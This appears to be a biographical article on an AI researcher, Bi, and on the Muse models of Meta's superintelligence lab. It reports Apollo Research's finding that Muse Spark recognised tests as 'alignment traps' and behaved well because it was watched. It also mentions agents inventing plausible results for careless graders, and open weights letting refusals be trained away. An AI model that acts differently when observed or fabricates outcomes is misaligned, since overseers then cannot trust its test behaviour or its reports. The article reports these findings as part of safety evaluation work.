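Bi gave a lecture at Columbia on 12 June 2025 called "Advancing the Frontier of Silicon Intelligence: the Past, Open Problems, and the Future". Columbia Engineering reports that it began with Alan Turing's idea of simulating an infant's brain and then educating it. In Bi's account, progress since then has come mostly from replacing hand-written knowledge with data and computation. Given enough data, neural networks overtook methods that engineers had refined for decades. Bi called the transformer, the design behind most large language models, "the most important architecture of the last decade", partly because developers can spread its calculations over many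 chips at once.

Bi then told the audience that data was holding progress back: "The scaling laws aren't failing, the data is." A scaling law is a formula for how a model's errors fall as developers add data, computation or size. If the part of the error that more data can remove shrinks in proportion to D^−0.3, where D is the amount of data, then ten times as much data halves that part, and halving it again takes a hundred times the original amount. The formula can remain accurate even as the supply of good text runs out.

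His remedy was better data and more efficient learning. *Rethinking the Data Moat*, an article in the investment newsletter *MBI Deep Dives*, reproduced some of the slides. According to the article, Bi argued that raw data is unlikely to have the best mix of material, and proposed "equalizing intelligence per token". He seems to have meant that a developer should change the mix until the model learns about as much from each piece of text as from any other. Ordinary pretraining gives every word the same weight, whether it comes from a cookie notice or a proof.

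Bi also asked for more "utility-aligned" data, which probably means data chosen to train useful abilities. "Aligned" here doesn't refer to making AI systems act as people intend. None of the published accounts of the lecture mentions safety or alignment in that sense, but they are short summaries of an hour-long event, so they don't show whether Bi discussed the subject or what he thinks about it.

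Bi thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have to adapt to new tasks and interact with its surroundings as well as solve mathematics problems, and he saw RL and "curiosity-driven exploration" as ways to get there. In the simple form of RL that compares each attempt with the average, a model that fails a problem every time gets the same score for every attempt and learns nothing. It has to explore other approaches before RL can reward it. Bi's research on YouTube dealt with a similar difficulty, in which a recommender couldn't learn about videos it never showed.

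The slides described human discovery as a loop in which people propose a task, learn what is already known, think, test their ideas against the world and add the results to common knowledge. In the newsletter's interpretation of the talk, Bi expected AI to speed up nearly every step, including the choice of task. He made an exception for testing. A model can practise easily in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result, but not in biology or experimental physics, where simulations don't exist or are too unrealistic.

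### Is data really the bottleneck?

Bi had some evidence for his confidence in RL. Two months before the lecture, OpenAI reported that o3 had kept improving with about ten times as much computation for RL. But the same result can count against him, because a shortage of human text may matter much less if a model can produce its own experience and learn from it.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) develops this objection. Its main argument is that progress in AI software largely consists of getting the same abilities from less data and computation. If AI systems become good enough at AI research, they could design a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. The learning method behind AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess is no use at Go. Forethought therefore expects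 a better method found inside a data centre to work on real jobs too.

Forethought partly agrees with Bi. It accepts that limited data has already reduced the gains from larger pretraining runs, and that improving data will become harder once models surpass the best human examples. It expects these problems to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating. It cites 2025, when a shortage of good internet text held progress back but new techniques such as RL kept up the overall pace.

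MBI Deep Dives compares Bi's lecture to an interview with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt estimates that developers could now train a model better than GPT-4 with the computation used for GPT-3, a 2020 model. He attributes most of the improvement in pretraining data to knowing what to keep and throw away, which he counts as progress in algorithms. Bi would presumably call the same work better data, so part of their disagreement is over labels.

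Bi partly answered Forethought's objection in his lecture, more than a year before its article came out. He asked for more efficient learning algorithms as well as better data, and the newsletter reports that he saw the greatest waste in how models learn. The objection is therefore stronger against the slogan that the data is failing than against his whole position.

Disagreement remains about fields that nobody can simulate well. Forethought thinks that a sufficiently efficient learner could gather the real-world data it needs in a few months. That seems plausible for office work, where people produce records all day, but less convincing for biology, where even a perfect learner has to wait for cells to grow.

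## The move to Meta and the present role

### The hires and the memo

Meta signed Bi on Friday 27 June 2025 together with three OpenAI colleagues, Jiahui Yu, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. Gurman and Wagner learned of the hires from unnamed sources, and none of the four responded to requests for comment. They describe Yu as the leader of OpenAI's perception team but Bi, Zhao and Ren only as "notable researchers", so their report doesn't confirm that Bi led multimodal post-training.

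The following Monday, Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) in a memo to staff. MSL combined Meta's AI research, AI product and Llama language model teams with a new lab for the next generation of models. Alexandr Wang, former chief executive of the data-labelling company Scale AI, became Meta's chief AI officer and head of MSL. Nat Friedman, who had run the software platform GitHub, took charge of AI products and applied research. Zuckerberg listed eleven recent hires, seven of them from OpenAI, and wrote that he wanted to reach the frontier "in the next year or so".

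Meta was hiring because it had fallen behind. Fortune reported that Llama 4, Meta's latest family of models, had performed worse than expected, and critics accused Meta of publishing misleading benchmark figures for it. Meta had also repeatedly delayed the largest version and had not yet released a reasoning model, although several American and Chinese rivals had. The hires fit that last gap, since Zuckerberg credited eight of the eleven, including Bi, with work on reasoning.

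Besides hiring researchers, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI as part of the deal that brought in Wang, and tried unsuccessfully to buy two AI start-ups, Safe Superintelligence and Perplexity. It planned to spend between $64 billion and $72 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, up from $28 billion in 2023.

### The dispute over pay

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the recruiting by publicly saying that Meta had offered his employees signing bonuses of up to $100 million. According to Zhidongxi's Chinese news article *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026), Meta spokesman Andy Stone countered that only a small number of leadership posts came with $100 million, and that this was the total package. A signing bonus is money for joining, while a total package can include salary and shares received over several years, so Altman and Stone may have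 been describing some of the same offers in different ways.

Zhidongxi guesses that Yu received one of these packages but gives no evidence. Gurman and Wagner mention multi-million-dollar packages in general. None of these reports gives a figure for Bi. According to the Wikipedia article *Meta Superintelligence Labs*, the hiring spree also pushed Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to recruit researchers themselves.

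### Bi's place in the lab

Zuckerberg made Zhao chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) in July 2025. Zhao would report to Wang, according to *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (Wagner, 2025). Zuckerberg wrote that Zhao had "co-founded the new lab" and had been its lead scientist from the first day. By then more than a dozen former OpenAI employees had joined Meta's AI unit. In August Meta split MSL into four subgroups.

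Much less is public about Bi's position. His profile reads "Research at Meta Superintelligence Labs, RL/post-training/agents". IQ.wiki calls him an AI researcher at MSL who contributes to "foundational AI systems", a phrase that could apply to almost anyone there. Neither source gives his formal title, subgroup or manager. The profile also doesn't mention multimodal models, the speciality in his OpenAI title. His work may have broadened, but a one-line profile is weak evidence for that.

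Meta announced Muse Spark, the lab's first model, and Muse Spark Open, a later version that anyone can download, without naming the researchers who built them. RL, post-training and agents are central to both, so Bi may well have worked on the models, but there is no public basis for crediting him with a particular method or result.

### The Muse models

Kahn (2026) reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta had spent billions of dollars on staff and equipment for the lab by the time it released Muse Spark. Five more releases followed within about six months.

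| Release in 2026 | Model | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | First multimodal reasoning model from MSL |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Better use of tools and computers, and delegation to other agents |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | More training on coding |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Longer tasks and more questions to the user |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Larger pretrained models |
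| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Version 1.2 as a download |

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gives the most detail about training. The lab rebuilt its pretraining methods over nine months and estimated that it could then match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. For the estimate, Meta trained a series of small models, fitted a scaling law to their results and compared the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. It attributes the gain to changes in the model's design, the training procedure and the choice of data, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Bi had asked for both better data and more efficient learning in his Columbia lecture.

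### Reinforcement learning in Muse Spark

Meta tracked the effect of RL with two scores. Pass@1 is the share of problems that the model solves in a single attempt, and pass@16 is the share it solves at least once in 16 attempts. RL can raise the first while lowering the second. For example, a model with a 10% chance of solving each problem in a set has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@16 of 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. If RL makes it always solve half the problems and never solve the others, both scores become 50%. The model is now far more reliable, but it no longer solves the other half even occasionally, so RL has no successes to build on there.

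On the training problems, both of Muse Spark's scores rose by about the same number of points with each tenfold increase in training steps. Its accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks that weren't in the training data. Meta takes these results as evidence that its RL made the model more reliable without narrowing the range of solutions it tries.

The lab also subtracted a penalty for long reasoning from the RL score. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point and the penalty is 0.02 points per 1,000 tokens of reasoning. On an easy problem, the model might be right 95% of the time with 2,000 tokens and 98% of the time with 10,000. The short attempt then scores 0.95 − 0.04 = 0.91 on average and the long one 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78, so RL favours the short one. On a hard problem, the same increase in length might raise the success rate from 40% to 80%. The short attempt then scores 0.36 on average and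 the long one 0.60, so RL favours the long one.

On some tests, including the AIME mathematics competition, this led to three phases of training. Muse Spark first improved by reasoning for longer. It then solved problems with far fewer tokens, which Meta calls thought compression. After that, its reasoning grew longer again as its results improved further. Perhaps the model had by then removed enough wasted steps to make extra tokens worth using.

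Long reasoning also keeps the user waiting, so Muse Spark's Contemplating mode runs several agents on a problem at the same time. Four agents running for a minute each use as much computation as one running for four minutes, but finish in about a quarter of the time. If each independently has a 40% chance of finding the answer, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. However, running more agents helps only if they can also compare and check their work to identify the right answer. In this mode, Muse Spark scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions in many subjects, and 38% on FrontierScience Research.

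Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, examined a version of Muse Spark from shortly before the launch. It found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model, meaning that Muse Spark often recognised that it was being tested. The model described some scenarios as "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should be honest because someone was evaluating it. When a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

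Meta's follow-up found early signs that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in a small number of alignment tests. None of these tests concerned the dangerous abilities or tendencies that Meta considered when deciding whether to launch. Meta released the model and said the problem needed more research.

### Training agents

In April, Meta said Muse Spark was still weak at long agent tasks and coding, and much of the later post-training Meta describes addressed these weaknesses. Many of the changes involved the harness, the program that connects a model to files, tools and tests. One harness might require the model to give line numbers when it edits a file, while another requires the exact text to replace. A model trained in only one harness may learn its conventions along with the general skill, and then make avoidable mistakes in others.

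For version 1.1, Meta trained the model in several coding harnesses, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Meta also trained it to work both as a lead agent, which divides up a job, and as a subagent, which does one part of it. If a job has three independent parts that take ten, six and four minutes, one agent needs twenty minutes, while three subagents working in parallel can finish in ten plus the time needed to divide and combine the work. The lead agent has to identify which parts are independent and give each subagent enough information to work alone.

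Despite these improvements, version 1.1 still ranked behind the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models on one coding leaderboard in July, Fortune (2026) reported. A month later, according to *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, as quoted by Willison (2026), Meta greatly increased the computation it used to train version 1.2 on coding and added more varied practice environments. It also trained the model together with Muse Code, its coding agent. This should help the model most inside Muse Code, while training in many harnesses should help it work in other companies' products.

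Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) describes training in a wider range of harnesses, with more attention to how an agent should behave when a task goes badly. For example, an agent that can't open a file could still write a plausible summary of it, and a careless grader might reward that. Meta trained version 1.3 to recognise such obstacles instead of inventing an outcome, to ask for help when stuck and to confirm before taking consequential actions. Meta delayed the strongest reasoning setting until it had finished more safety tests.

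In Meta's internal engineering comparisons, Muse Spark 1.3 used about 20% fewer tool calls and 25% fewer tokens than version 1.2, according to AlternativeTo's *Meta introduces Muse Spark 1.3 for agentic and coding work* (2026). Meta also reported better performance on agent and coding work.

Zuckerberg described how he uses an agent with video in *Muse Wonder* (2026), an October interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint. Cameras in his gym record him practising martial arts, and Meta's Muse agent comments on his balance and position between rounds. The agent writes its own code to pull still images from the video. It once took 30 seconds to reply, half of the one-minute break, so he told it to make itself faster. He said Meta trains its models from start to finish to be good personal agents, which makes multimodal ability especially important to the company.

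### Muse Wonder and the open model

Developers can't train a personal agent on every request it will receive, so it matters whether post-training helps with tasks outside the training set. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares Muse Spark 1.3 with Muse Wonder Full. The researchers plotted each model's score on the kinds of tasks that post-training had targeted against its score on other kinds, at several levels of reasoning effort.

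More reasoning improved both models on the unfamiliar tasks. But Muse Wonder Full did better on them than its score on the familiar tasks would predict, based on the trend for Muse Spark 1.3. Meta's explanation is that post-training gains carry over more effectively when the pretrained model is larger and stronger.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the two models may also have had different post-training and Meta chose which tasks to count as unfamiliar. Giving the same post-training to a small and a large pretrained model would be a better test. If Meta is right, a post-training team's success depends heavily on the model it receives from the pretraining team, which is another reason to be careful about crediting individuals.

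Three days later Meta made version 1.2 available for download. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The model uses 42 billion of them, about 5%, for each token. It fits on two high-end Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Many developers can use it for free, but the licence limits commercial use.

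Outside developers can continue post-training the model, including with RL, using tools described in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Open weights also make safety harder to guarantee, because further training can weaken a model's refusals. Meta can add filters or block users on its own service, but not when people run the model on their own hardware. Because of these risks, Meta gave the open version additional safety post-training, and says it met the company's thresholds for release.

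### Departures and new arrivals

Yu, who had left OpenAI on the same day as Bi, announced in August 2026 that he was leaving Meta to start a company. He said he wanted to work on something vital to humanity's future that few people were exploring, but didn't say what it was. Zhidongxi reports that Yu helped set up Meta's TBD Lab and worked there mainly on multimodal models. It credits his team with Muse Spark and Meta's image and video generators.

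The article also names Ruoming Pang as a departure from the group in the June 2025 memo, although the memo doesn't list him. The article doesn't mention Bi, Zhao or Ren leaving, which is some evidence that all three were still at Meta in August, but it isn't a careful count.

Yann LeCun, who had been at Meta for more than a decade and was chief scientist of FAIR, its older research group, left in November 2025 to found a company. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch, who joined Meta later in 2025 than Bi, was also leaving by September 2026. Tulloch had put off leaving until Meta launched its Muse models and assistant.

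Meta was still recruiting from OpenAI. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz joined MSL in August 2026. He had returned to OpenAI earlier that year after working at Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati.
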